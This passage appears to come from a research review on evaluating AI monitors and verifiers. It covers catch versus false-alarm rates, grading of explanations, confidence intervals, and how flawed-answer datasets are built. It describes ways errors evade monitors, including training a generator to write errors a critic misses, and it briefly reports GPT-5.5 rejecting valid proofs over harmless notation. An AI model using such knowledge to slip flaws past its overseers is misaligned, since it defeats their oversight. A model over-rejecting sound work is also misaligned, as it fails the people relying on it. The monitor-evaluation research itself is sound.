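Verifiers with similar overall scores can differ widely in how often they catch invalid proofs and accept valid ones. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a balanced F1 of 65.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 64.4. GPT-5.2 caught 65.0 per cent of invalid proofs and accepted 66.9 per cent of valid ones, while Gemini caught 49.0 per cent and accepted 94.0 per cent.

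If 100 of 1,000 proofs are invalid, GPT-5.2 would catch 16 more of them than Gemini and wrongly flag 244 more valid ones. It is the better choice only if missing an invalid proof is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 500 are invalid, GPT-5.2 would catch 80 more and wrongly flag about 136 more, so it is the better choice once a miss is about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. When a paper reports the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, readers can do this calculation using their own judgment of how bad each error is.

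### Grading the explanation

None of these measures takes into account why a monitor flagged an answer. Suppose a monitor correctly flags the misleading answer about traffic cameras, but its stated reason is that a fall from 80 to 60 is not 25 per cent. A councillor who checks the arithmetic will find that this objection is false, and may well trust the answer more than before.

A judge can also reach a correct verdict without checking anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* classified the reasoning behind judges' verdicts. When gpt-oss could read opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it tended to rely on them without working through the problem, even when its verdict was correct. Such a judge would probably do badly when both statements were wrong.

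To measure whether a monitor found the real flaw, researchers have experts describe the flaw and then compare the monitor's explanation with that description. Thousands of such comparisons would take experts a long time, so another model usually makes them. Kong and colleagues call theirs a meta-verifier. They tell it to treat the expert's notes as the truth and not to judge the proof itself. An objection counts only if it names the step the expert marked, gives materially the same reason, and has support in the text of the proof. The meta-verifier then assigns one of four levels:

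| Level | Mark | Requirement on a flawed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | Finds the first fatal error and all smaller errors before it, with no significant false objections |
| Basic match | 0.75 | Finds the first fatal error but misses some smaller ones or adds a few minor false objections |
| Poor match | 0.5 | Rejects the proof but misses the first fatal error, or buries it among false objections |
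| Wrong verdict | 0 | Accepts the proof |

GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 per cent under this scheme, an average of about 0.75 marks per rejected proof. Nearly every explanation could have been a basic match, or half could have been exact and half poor. In the second case, GPT-5.5 would have explained the flaw properly in only about 37 per cent of the invalid proofs. The share of explanations at each level would be more informative than the average because it would distinguish between these cases.

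*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a stricter rule for models that choose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. An explanation scores 1 if it identifies the planted error and 0 if it says only that the other answer is better or names a different error. The rule gives no credit for lucky guesses, but it could penalise a model for pointing out a real error that nobody planted.

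Recchia and colleagues use a model to judge whether the monitor and the expert describe the same error, and report the share of flawed solutions for which they do. Some of their medical questions have descriptions from more than one clinician, but they use only the main clinician's. A monitor that detected an error only another clinician had described would therefore get no credit.

If nobody has listed the errors in advance, people can check each objection after the monitor makes it. *Counsel* (2026) did this for three models that judged records of AI agents' work. Annotators decided whether each flagged location and critique was correct, and they saw the complete record, whereas the judges had seen only the steps up to that point. They reviewed only records in which a judge had flagged something, because searching the others would have meant doing the judges' task themselves. The method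 therefore measures the precision of objections but not the catch rate, so a judge that made one correct objection and missed ten errors would have perfect precision.

Measuring only whether a critique mentions a known bug ignores any bugs the critique invents. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include the known bug and also more likely to include invented ones. They therefore had people rate each critique on several seven-point scales, including whether it mentioned the known bug, missed any severe problem, and contained a trivial complaint or a fake problem. Raters saw four critiques of the same code side by side without knowing who or what had written them. Nobody rated their own critique in the evaluation, because people had given their own work inflated ratings during data collection.

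### Checking the grader

A model that grades explanations can make mistakes too, so researchers compare a sample of its grades with people's. The meta-verifier that Kong and colleagues used agreed with experts 96.7 per cent of the time. It runs on gpt-oss-120b, which was one of the weakest verifiers on the same benchmark. A weak verifier can still grade explanations well because deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same error is much easier than finding the error.

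An agreement of 96.7 per cent is high enough to show that scoring verdicts alone overstates performance, but too low to rank models whose scores are close. The two highest scores with explanations included were 65.1 and 64.9, and a few mistaken grades could reverse their order. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the eleven verifiers tested, so it graded its own explanations as well as those of the other ten.

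A grader can agree well with human annotators on average and still work badly for some monitors. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested an automatic tool that reads a judge model's explanation and infers which verdict it supports. The tool agreed with human annotators on 95 per cent of explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 54 per cent of those by Qwen3-32B. Each figure is based on 24 to 39 explanations, so both are rough, but a 41-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. According to the paper, differences between judges may partly reflect how well the tool can read their explanations. Graders should therefore be compared with people separately for each monitor, which takes a larger sample than a single overall figure.

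Recchia and colleagues list their grader as a possible source of bias, because it may favour certain ways of describing an error. They call it Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the version identifier they give belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tested both models. Anyone repeating the grading would have to find out which one they used as the grader.

Human graders also disagree, though less when they have a description of the flaw. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was ordinary model-written code without a known bug. Expert descriptions therefore make grades more reliable, whether a person or a model assigns them.

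### Human baselines

Whether a monitor outperforms experts depends on who the experts are, how many work on each answer, and how much time and equipment they have. McAleese and colleagues compared their critic with contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and they could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. In a separate experiment on competition problems, contractors from the same pool had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from two and could not run any code. Results from one setting are weak evidence of how people would perform in the other.

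McAleese and colleagues say that their contractors represent the people who produced training data for ChatGPT, not the best possible reviewers. Their comparison is useful to a company that employs such contractors, but it doesn't show whether a specialist in the relevant software library would have found the bugs that the contractors missed. The researchers believe the contractors missed bugs partly because they lacked this specialist knowledge.

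The number of experts matters because a group can correct individual mistakes. If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 90 per cent of the time. Recchia and colleagues used the majority vote of three clinicians as the baseline for surgery but used a single clinician for their general medical questions. Almost every model beat the single clinician, and the researchers acknowledge that a group might have done better.

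People and models should also be scored on the same answers. In the surgery dataset, the clinicians' F1 of 0.940 and the best model's 0.936 are not directly comparable, because the clinicians were scored on 168 sentences and the model on 1,813. Passing every sentence would score 0.87 on the clinicians' set and 0.81 on the model's, so the model beat that baseline by more than the clinicians did.

Recchia and colleagues had no human baseline for two of their datasets, so they used OpenAI's o3 as a substitute. They gave it both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error in the flawed one. On GPQA Diamond Plus, its description matched the expert's 78.5 per cent of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the expert's choice of first error is probably debatable, so even an excellent monitor might not reach 100 per cent. The best monitor, which did not see the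 correct solution, reached 69.1 per cent.

### Confidence intervals

A catch rate from a small sample could easily have been higher or lower with different examples. If a monitor catches a share *p* of *n* independent flawed answers, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of *p*. The final verifier that Kong and colleagues trained caught 85 per cent of what appear to be 60 flawed proofs, which gives an interval of about 9 percentage points either way. It accepted 79.4 per cent of 34 sound proofs, which gives an interval of about 14 points either way.

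The formula gives intervals that are too narrow when many items share one question. The surgery dataset has four solutions for each question and about 11 sentences in each solution. If a monitor is wrong about the operation, it will probably misjudge several of those sentences, so they aren't independent evidence of its performance.

Clustered standard errors correct for correlation between a monitor's results on the same question. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), perfectly correlated results count as one observation, and if the results are uncorrelated, the correction has no effect. When each question has *m* items and the average correlation between them is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). By the same reasoning, nine correlated judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

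The 1,813 surgery sentences come from 53 questions, about 34 each. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between sentences from the same question, the standard error roughly doubles, and the sentences provide as much information as about 420 independent ones. For a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the confidence interval would widen from 1.4 percentage points either way to 2.9. Repeated runs create the same problem, because eight verdicts on one proof provide less information than one verdict on each of eight proofs. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, properly clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones, which is equivalent to having less than one ninth of the data.

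F1 is not a simple average, so Recchia and colleagues used the cluster bootstrap to calculate its confidence interval. They drew groups of related items at random from the dataset, with some groups appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the score from all the items drawn. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results. One published interval is clearly a mistake. The table gives a range of 0.741 to 0.867 for a score of 0.401 on a set of programming arguments. That range doesn't contain the score and is identical to the range for one of the medical results.

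Resampling can't make up for having too few questions. The law dataset's 522 sentences come from only 40 solutions, four for each of ten questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formulas are unreliable for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. It tested clustered standard errors on simulated data in which a model's performance varied between groups of questions, and it favours a Bayesian method that models this variation.

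Readers also need to check an interval's confidence level. McAleese and colleagues report that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people in 62.8 per cent of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, with an interval of 60.5 to 65.1. This is a 69 per cent interval, which extends about one standard error on each side. The 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 58 to 67, still clearly above an even split.

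## What each record in a dataset of flaws must contain

Researchers score a monitor by comparing its answers with labels, so the score can only reflect failures that the labels cover. If a dataset labels a solution only as "flawed", researchers can tell whether a monitor rejected the solution, but not whether it identified the flaw. A fuller record has seven fields: a clear question, a verified correct solution, a flawed solution, the location of the flaw, a description of it, the views of several annotators, and a mark that shows whether the record is reliable.

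Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws because few datasets had both correct solutions and flawed ones with the errors marked. They released it in March 2025, and a revised version with newer models appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. One of its five groups of data, Python650, contains arguments about whether computer programs are correct. The table lists the other four and shows the three parts of CELS separately. Lojban is a constructed language that dates from 1987.

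| Dataset | Contents | Who checked it | Records marked reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | Two clinicians per question | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct and flawed solutions to hard science questions | 20 experts, 17 with PhDs | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance | The researchers | 190 of 190 |
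| CELS Law | Arguments about contract and evidence law | Three US attorneys per question | 40 of 40 |
| CELS Lojban | Arguments about Lojban grammar | Two experienced speakers | 120 of 192 |
| CELS Surgery | Arguments about surgical cases | A surgical resident and a general practitioner | 212 of 220 |

The perfect figure for Modified TheoremQA reflects earlier filtering. The researchers started with 187 questions that had written solutions and kept 95, each with one correct and one flawed solution. They dropped the rest for reasons such as mistakes in the original data or explanations without enough detail to check.

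On these datasets, a monitor must judge whether a solution is correct or flawed and, if it is flawed, identify the same error as the expert. In CELS, it does this for every sentence.

### The question and the two solutions

The question in one Modified TheoremQA record is whether the rational numbers form a group under the operation *a* ∘ *b* = *a* + *b* + 3. A group must meet several conditions, including (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c* = *a* ∘ (*b* ∘ *c*). The correct solution shows that each condition holds, so its answer is yes. The flawed solution gives the left side as *a* + *b* + *c* + 6 but the right side as *a* + (*b* + *c* + 3), omitting the second 3, which the outer operation adds. The two sides therefore appear to differ, and the solution's answer is no.

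The question in each record must have only one reasonable reading. If it has two, researchers can't tell whether a monitor misread the question or chose the other reading. Kong and colleagues examined 17 valid proofs that the small open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B had rejected, and attributed five of the rejections to a mismatch in interpretation. They could treat these as the model's mistakes because experts had already checked the wording of each problem.

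A dataset must include correct solutions so that false alarms can be measured. Without them, a monitor that rejects everything gets a perfect score. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the same analysis, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

Someone also has to check the reasoning in the correct solution, since a right answer can follow from a bad argument. For GPQA Diamond Plus, a model rewrote the original explanations as numbered steps, and experts reviewed the results. Of the 191 solutions marked reliable, the experts revised or rewrote 45 and found no problems in 143. For the other three, they confirmed only that the rewriting had added no new errors. The flawed solutions also use numbered steps, so a monitor can't distinguish them from the correct ones by layout.

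Flawed solutions show when a monitor misses errors, but a monitor could correctly reject many of them without reading the argument. Nearly all the flawed solutions in Modified TheoremQA end in a wrong answer, as do those in GPQA Diamond Plus, so a monitor could solve the problem itself and compare the final answers. This method would fail on four of the 95 flawed solutions in Modified TheoremQA, whose answers are correct by coincidence. Four such cases are too few to show whether a monitor relies on it.

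### The place of the flaw

Each record must show where the flaw is. Otherwise, researchers won't notice if a monitor rejects a flawed solution because of a step that is correct. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), a system built on GPT-4o looked for 33 flaws deliberately inserted into descriptions of policy studies. It detected 73 to 76 per cent of the flaws but located only 64 to 70 per cent.

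Eleven of the 33 were omissions. The system missed six of these, answering "unknown" each time because the researchers had deleted the passage it was searching for. If the place field accepts only a step number, annotators cannot record such a flaw, or the one in the misleading answer about traffic cameras. The field should also let them state what is missing and where it belongs.

When a solution contains several errors, annotators can mark only the first or check the whole chain of reasoning. Kong and colleagues cite PRM800K and ProcessBench as examples of first-error labelling. PRM800K, released by OpenAI researchers in 2023, contains 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. ProcessBench, from 2024, requires a monitor to identify only the earliest wrong step.

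First-error labelling takes less work, and it avoids having to decide whether a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake is right or wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts such a step as wrong, because a competition solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks. The CELS reviewers seem to have judged each sentence more on its own. In one argument about a Lojban sentence, sentence 3 divides it into the wrong grammatical parts, and sentence 4 says that this structure is correct. Both reviewers marked sentence 3 as flawed and found no problem with sentence 4, presumably because the Lojban sentence is grammatical. Under the competition rule, sentence 4 would probably be wrong as well, since it relies on the faulty analysis. Two datasets can therefore give different labels to the same text, and a monitor's score on single steps will depend on which rule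 the annotators followed.

Labelling everything takes a lot of work. Hard2Verify's 200 solutions took more than 500 hours to label, or over two and a half hours each. The annotators had the official competition solutions to compare with, and their labels went through three rounds of review.

Researchers can work out the first error from labels on every step, but they can't work out the labels of later steps from the first error alone. Pandit and colleagues used this to compare two ways of asking models for the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a balanced F1 of 52.5 when they asked it directly for the first wrong step, and 62.8 when they asked it to label every step and took the first one it marked as wrong. Several weaker models did worse when asked to label every step. A low score on finding the first error may therefore partly reflect how the researchers asked the question.

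Even labeling every step doesn't show which errors matter, so Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. If a monitor were scored only on finding the first error, it would get full credit for stopping at the sign error in the proof about the circle. Experts still have to decide which gaps are fatal, and their decisions may depend on how much detail they expect from a proof at that level.

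### The description of the flaw

A monitor can flag the right step for the wrong reason. In the group example, it might flag step 2 on the grounds that the sum of two rational numbers isn't always rational. The step is wrong, but that reason is false.

In results from the first version of FindTheFlaws, models with similar scores for their verdicts differed widely in how often they named the actual error. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had verdict F1 scores of 0.691, 0.695 and 0.700. GPT-4o named the error identified by the expert in 41.0 per cent of the flawed solutions, compared with 61.8 per cent for o3-mini and 65.4 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because GPT-4o flagged fewer of the flawed solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also named more errors than GPT-4o, although its verdict F1 was only 0.531, so choosing between these two by their verdicts would have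 favoured the model that named fewer errors.

Descriptions also separate outright errors from misleading statements. CELS reviewers looked for sentences that were illogical, untrue, or true but misleading, and the dataset gives all of these the same label, "flawed". One argument includes the statement that in Lojban the subject comes first, then the predicate, then the object. A reviewer commented that the sentence was not necessarily false but implied this was the only possible order, whereas Lojban allows any. Without that comment, researchers couldn't tell whether a monitor that failed to flag the sentence had missed a false statement or a misleading one.

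Someone then has to decide whether the monitor and the expert describe the same error. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in designs for machine-learning research, counts a match only if a single point in the monitor's critique identifies the element that changed, what it changed to, and why the change causes a problem. This prevents a monitor from getting credit for scattered, vague complaints. The match also fails if the monitor's proposed fix would put the planted flaw back. In the group example, the monitor would have to report that the right side of the equation lacks the 3 from the outer operation, and that this is why the two sides appear to differ.

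The same rule has a separate category for a critique that finds a different, plausible flaw. In FindTheFlaws, the grader can only call two explanations "equivalent" or "different", so a real error that the expert overlooked counts the same as an invented one.

### How the best models compared with the baselines

The table gives the best score by any model in the 2026 version of FindTheFlaws. The score for verdicts is F1, with correct solutions as the positive class. The other score is the share of flawed solutions or sentences in which the monitor named the error the expert recorded.

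| Dataset | Verdict, best model | Verdict, baseline | Naming the error, best model | Naming the error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.344 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.799 | none | 0.691 | 0.785 |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.872 | none | 0.874 | 0.905 |
| CELS Law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.819 | 0.587 |
| CELS Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| CELS Surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.819 | 0.846 |

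The models had a large lead over the clinicians on Adversarial MedQA, but only one clinician judged each question. The clinicians accepted 92 per cent of the correct solutions but caught only 44 per cent of the flawed ones, which gives an F1 score not much better than approving everything would. The models may also have had an advantage, because MedQA has been public since 2021 and they could have seen its answer key in training. Recchia and colleagues checked in May 2024 that the answers did not appear on the first page of Google results, but a model could have learned them from elsewhere.

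On GPQA Diamond Plus, the baseline is o3 when shown both solutions. Recchia and colleagues report that o3 was also the strongest monitor on this dataset. The gap between its two scores suggests that it missed some errors it could identify when given the right answer, but the confidence intervals overlap.

The baseline also depends on which model is used in this role. The first version of the study used a different model, which scored 0.738 on GPQA Diamond Plus and 0.926 on Modified TheoremQA. Neither figure is a firm upper limit on a monitor's score.

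The newest models in these tests, o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from April and May 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### When annotators disagree

Researchers comparing agreement between datasets have to allow for chance, because two annotators who guess will agree more often when they have fewer options. Cohen's kappa does this with the formula κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the two annotators agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

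In FindTheFlaws, the two surgery reviewers agreed on 79.9 per cent of sentences, while the two clinicians in Adversarial MedQA agreed on 60.8 per cent of questions. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are much closer, at 0.577 and 0.510. Two reviewers would agree by chance on about 52 per cent of the surgery sentences, which they either flagged or passed, but on only 20 per cent of exam questions with five options.

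Disagreement can mean that someone made a mistake, in which case the label may be bad, or that the question has no single answer. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key, and the researchers marked these records as unreliable. They suggest that the clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or that the mostly British clinicians may have followed different standards from those of the American exam.

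The published agreement rates imply that the clinicians agreed with each other on about 194 of the 319 questions, and on about 115 of the 222 reliable ones. They must therefore have given the same answer on about 79 of the 97 unreliable questions, or 81 per cent. Random mistakes can't explain this, because if both had picked at random from the four options not in the key, they would have agreed only 25 per cent of the time.

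A bad key or a difference in national practice could explain why the clinicians disagreed with the key. But they could also read GPT-4's answer before giving their own, and according to the key, that answer was wrong in 95 of the 97 cases. A persuasive wrong answer might have misled both clinicians who answered a question. There is some evidence for this from the last 170 questions, for which the researchers warned the clinicians that GPT-4 got only 20 per cent right. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the key 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 45.6 per cent. Agreement hardly changed among the other clinicians, who shared the second set of answers. A record should therefore include what annotators saw and knew before they gave their views.

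Clinicians disagreed on some of the medical records marked reliable. A record qualified if at least one clinician agreed with the key, and on about 107 of the 222 that qualified, the other clinician chose a different answer. A user who wants firmer labels could keep only the 115 questions on which both clinicians agreed with the key, but only because the dataset stores each clinician's view.

The Lojban questions are a clearer case of questions without a single answer. A computer program had confirmed that one sentence in each pair was grammatical and the other was not, but one reviewer argued that in 18 of the 48 questions neither sentence was correct, because both broke some rules of sentence construction. The other reviewer, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, replied that speakers disagree about whether breaking such a rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. More checking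 would not have settled this. The researchers marked the 18 questions so that users could leave them out. They learned what the dispute was about only because the reviewers had explained their votes.

CELS also has an "ambiguous" label for sentences that only one reviewer criticised, which the evaluation leaves out. Researchers therefore can't tell from the scores whether a monitor is confident about points on which experts differ. They could test for this by keeping the ambiguous sentences in a separate set and checking whether the monitor expresses doubt about them.

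Other experts may dispute a label that two reviewers agreed on. Three more clinicians checked 168 surgery sentences on which the original reviewers had agreed, and their majority verdict matched the label 91.1 per cent of the time. On the full set of 1,813 sentences, o3-mini matched 91.2 per cent of the labels, and neither o3 nor Claude Opus 4 had a higher F1. Some of the remaining mismatches may be due to doubtful labels instead of mistakes by the models. If so, a better monitor would score only slightly higher on this dataset.

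### Wrong answer keys

Users can set disputed records aside, but they will trust a wrong answer key until someone checks it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether models can fix real problems in open-source Python software. Its answer key is a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, some of these tests rejected correct repairs. In 2024, the company had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

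In 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found that 59.4 per cent of the problems still had serious faults in the tests, the description or both. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required particular details of implementation and so rejected programs that worked.

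The 138 problems are not a random sample, because problems with faulty tests are hard to solve consistently and so were more likely to end up in the audit. The 59.4 per cent comes to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Adversarial MedQA has a similar weakness. Its designers chose questions on which GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key, which selects for wrong keys as well as hard questions.

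If researchers label programs with such tests, a monitor that correctly accepts a working program will appear to have missed a flaw. Suppose a share *e* of the answers labelled "flawed" are actually sound. A monitor with a true catch rate *C* and a true false alarm rate *F* will then appear to catch (1 − *e*)*C* + *eF* of the flaws. With *e* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.9, a monitor that flags 10 per cent of sound answers appears to catch 74 per cent of flaws. One that flags 60 per cent of sound answers appears to catch 84 per cent, although it is no better at finding real flaws. Wrong labels of this kind reward false alarms, and a monitor trained on them would learn to raise more.

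Strong models can help estimate how many answers in a dataset's key are wrong. Recchia and colleagues cite an estimate that between 74 and 100 per cent of the answers in GPQA Diamond are correct. They think 74 per cent is too low, because o3 reportedly matched 87.7 per cent of the key, which would be difficult if more than 12.3 per cent of it were wrong. This argument assumes that o3 did not learn the key in training, because if it had, it could have repeated the key's mistakes.

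Records on which a strong model disagrees with the label are an obvious place to look for errors, and OpenAI's audit took roughly this approach. A fair audit also needs a random sample of the records on which the model and the label agree. If researchers correct only the disagreements, the wrong labels that the model agrees with will remain, and the corrected dataset will overstate the performance of that model and of others that make the same mistakes.

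## Where flawed examples come from and whether they resemble real ones

Dataset builders can collect errors that models made on their own, or insert errors into sound answers. A monitor will face natural errors in use, but someone has to find them first. Builders already know where the inserted errors are, but those errors may not resemble natural ones.

| Source | Cost | Certainty of the label | Difficulty | Likeness to errors in use |
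|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | High, unless a test can find them | As good as the experts or the test | Mixed | High, for the model that made them |
| Natural errors that fooled a model | High, since builders discard most candidates | Lower, because wrong labels also look like hard cases | High for that model | Covers only the hard cases |
| Errors that experts insert | High | High | High, if experts aim for subtlety | Uncertain |
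| Errors that a prompted model inserts | Low | Moderate, since an edit may do no harm | Varies with the prompt | Uncertain, often small and local |
| Errors from a model trained to fool a critic | Low after training | As good as the automatic test | High for that critic | Perhaps closest to deliberate deceit |

### Natural errors

Labelling flawed answers in specialist subjects mainly takes experts' time. Recchia and colleagues report that the clinicians who reviewed GPT-4's answers for Adversarial MedQA said they spent a median of 29 minutes per question. With two clinicians on each of 319 questions, that comes to roughly 300 hours. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *SPC* that such labels become outdated quickly, because new models make different mistakes.

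Natural errors are easier to find in software, where a failed test can reveal a bug. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to add features to existing Python projects without breaking anything. Whenever a new feature made an existing test fail, they kept the broken program. They also told the same agent to insert subtle bugs on purpose, which allows a comparison with the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

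| | Real bugs | Deliberate bugs | Unintended bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the code change, in tokens | 394 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Average number of files changed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Share that Claude Sonnet 4 could repair | 66.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

Sonwane and colleagues argue that the unintended bugs are more realistic because their mix of types is closer to that of human bugs. The deliberate bugs fell mostly into two types, one of which was errors in keeping stored data consistent. But on all three measures in the table, the deliberate bugs are closer to the real ones. The unintended bugs come with a whole new feature, which makes the change long and the bug hard to find. A dataset can therefore resemble real errors in one respect but not another. Producing unintended bugs also depends on the model making mistakes, so Sonwane and colleagues expect the method to become less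 effective as models improve.

Researchers can instead take bugs from the histories of public projects, where programmers have already fixed them. The labels on these examples can be wrong, because a code change may not have fixed anything. *Bogus Bugs, Duplicates, and Revealing Comments* (2025) examined Megadiff, a dataset of code changes, and found that roughly 6 per cent of its single-line cases altered only debugging code.

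### Selecting the errors that fool a model

Many natural errors are too obvious to separate good monitors from bad ones, so dataset builders often keep only the hard cases. This raises the share of flawed answers in the dataset. For example, if a builder keeps only the questions where a model disagreed with the answer key, every answer in the dataset is wrong according to the key.

The dataset's builder then has to add correct answers back. For Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues combined 255 wrong answers by GPT-4 with 64 right ones. They chose this mix so that GPT-4 would score 20 per cent, the same as random guessing among five options. A monitor that flagged every answer would be right 80 per cent of the time.

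Their programming dataset, Python650, has equal numbers of flawed and correct programs. GPT-4 inserted subtle bugs into programs, and the researchers ran tests to confirm that each altered program failed. They then selected 325 programs whose bug GPT-4 missed when asked to look for one, and added 325 correct programs written by people for other problems. The two halves differ in difficulty because only the flawed programs had to fool GPT-4. A monitor will probably miss a larger share of these bugs than of ordinary inserted ones, with no matching rise in its false alarms. Including correct programs that GPT-4 had wrongly rejected would make the two halves more alike. Repairing flawed answers, as Kong and colleagues did with proofs, is another way to get correct answers that are difficult to judge.

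Selecting the examples that a model missed also understates that model's ability. Suppose a model has an even chance of catching each of 1,000 bugs on any run. It will miss about 500 on the first run, and if the builder keeps only those, the model's catch rate on that run is zero by construction. On a second run, it would catch about 250 of them. Some of the apparent difficulty is bad luck, so the first-run score is not comparable with other models' scores.

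### Inserting errors on purpose

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code that a model had written. For GPQA Diamond Plus, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft flawed solutions to science questions, and experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts. The instructions to experts asked for errors that could fool a non-expert with a calculator and internet access, but with a first error clear enough that other experts would agree on its location. In 19 cases, the researchers changed the answer options, most often because the expert could not argue convincingly for any of the wrong ones. The resulting errors are ones that an expert could defend, and a model might not make the same ones.

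A prompted model can insert thousands of errors without an expert. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, did this with great control over what changed. They started from TrickyBugs, a collection of 3,043 programs that people had submitted to programming competitions, all containing bugs, and 1,361 corrected programs. The procedure had three steps:

1. A single prompt asked GPT-5 to insert exactly one new bug into each program. The bug had to belong to one of five classes: input and output, variables and data, conditions, loops, or functions. The model had to leave existing bugs, comments and formatting alone, and report the class and position of the new bug.
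2. The researchers repeated this with the smaller open model gpt-oss-20b.
3. A script checked that each altered program had no syntax or compilation errors.

Including the original programs, this gave 11,851 buggy programs. Of these, 3,043 have only human bugs, 6,086 have both human bugs and a model's bug, and 2,722 have only a model's bug. Where a corrected version exists, researchers can compare five versions of the same program that share one set of tests.

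Granger and colleagues acknowledge that faults that models make naturally would be more realistic. They inserted faults instead because it is often unclear which parts of a program a model wrote, and because much of the relevant code is private. They present the dataset as a controlled baseline and hope to add natural faults later.

The check in step 3 is the weak point because a program can compile after an edit that doesn't change its behaviour, which makes the label "buggy" wrong. Running the tests would resolve many of these cases in the corrected programs, since a program that newly fails a test has a real bug. It would resolve fewer in the programs with human bugs, which should already fail at least one test.

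In a small trial on 135 programs, a model repaired fewer programs when they had both a human bug and a model bug than when they had only one, and it repaired none of the C++ programs with both. Granger and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of bug interact, but the result could also arise without any interaction, because the model had to fix two bugs instead of one. If it fixed each bug 60 per cent of the time, independently, it would fix both only 36 per cent of the time.

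In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into peer reviews of machine-learning papers. A model rewrote single sentences to misdescribe the paper, for instance by changing a number or claiming that a comparison was missing. A model also checked the rewrites and discarded any that meant the same as the original. This check shows that the meaning changed, but not that the new sentence is false. The sentences treated as sound may also contain errors, because human reviewers make mistakes. The researchers reduced this risk by using only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' assessments of a paper.

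How natural these insertions look depends on the model and the prompt. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI-written code that contained both natural and inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were typically small, local changes, and most resembled plausible near misses. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues had less success prompting models for realistic errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that no solver would plausibly make.

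### Training a model to write convincing errors

Chen and colleagues trained a model, the generator, to write errors that a critic model would miss. Both began as copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generator takes a correct step from a solution to a mathematics problem, chooses one of five types of error, and rewrites the step to contain that error.

To test automatically whether the new step counts as wrong, another model then completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The researchers keep the pair only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75 per cent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. If the critic marks the altered step as wrong, it earns a reward and the generator gets a penalty. If the critic marks the step as correct, the generator earns the reward and the critic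 gets the penalty. Chen and colleagues found that this training worked better when the generator and critic were evenly matched, so in the second round they paired the improved generator with the original critic.

The test needs no human labels, but it measures whether a step ruins the solution rather than whether the step is false. It would not count a false step as an error if the solver later corrects it, so the training data will contain few recoverable errors. It could also count a true step as an error if that step leads the solver into a dead end, and so teach the critic to flag sound reasoning.

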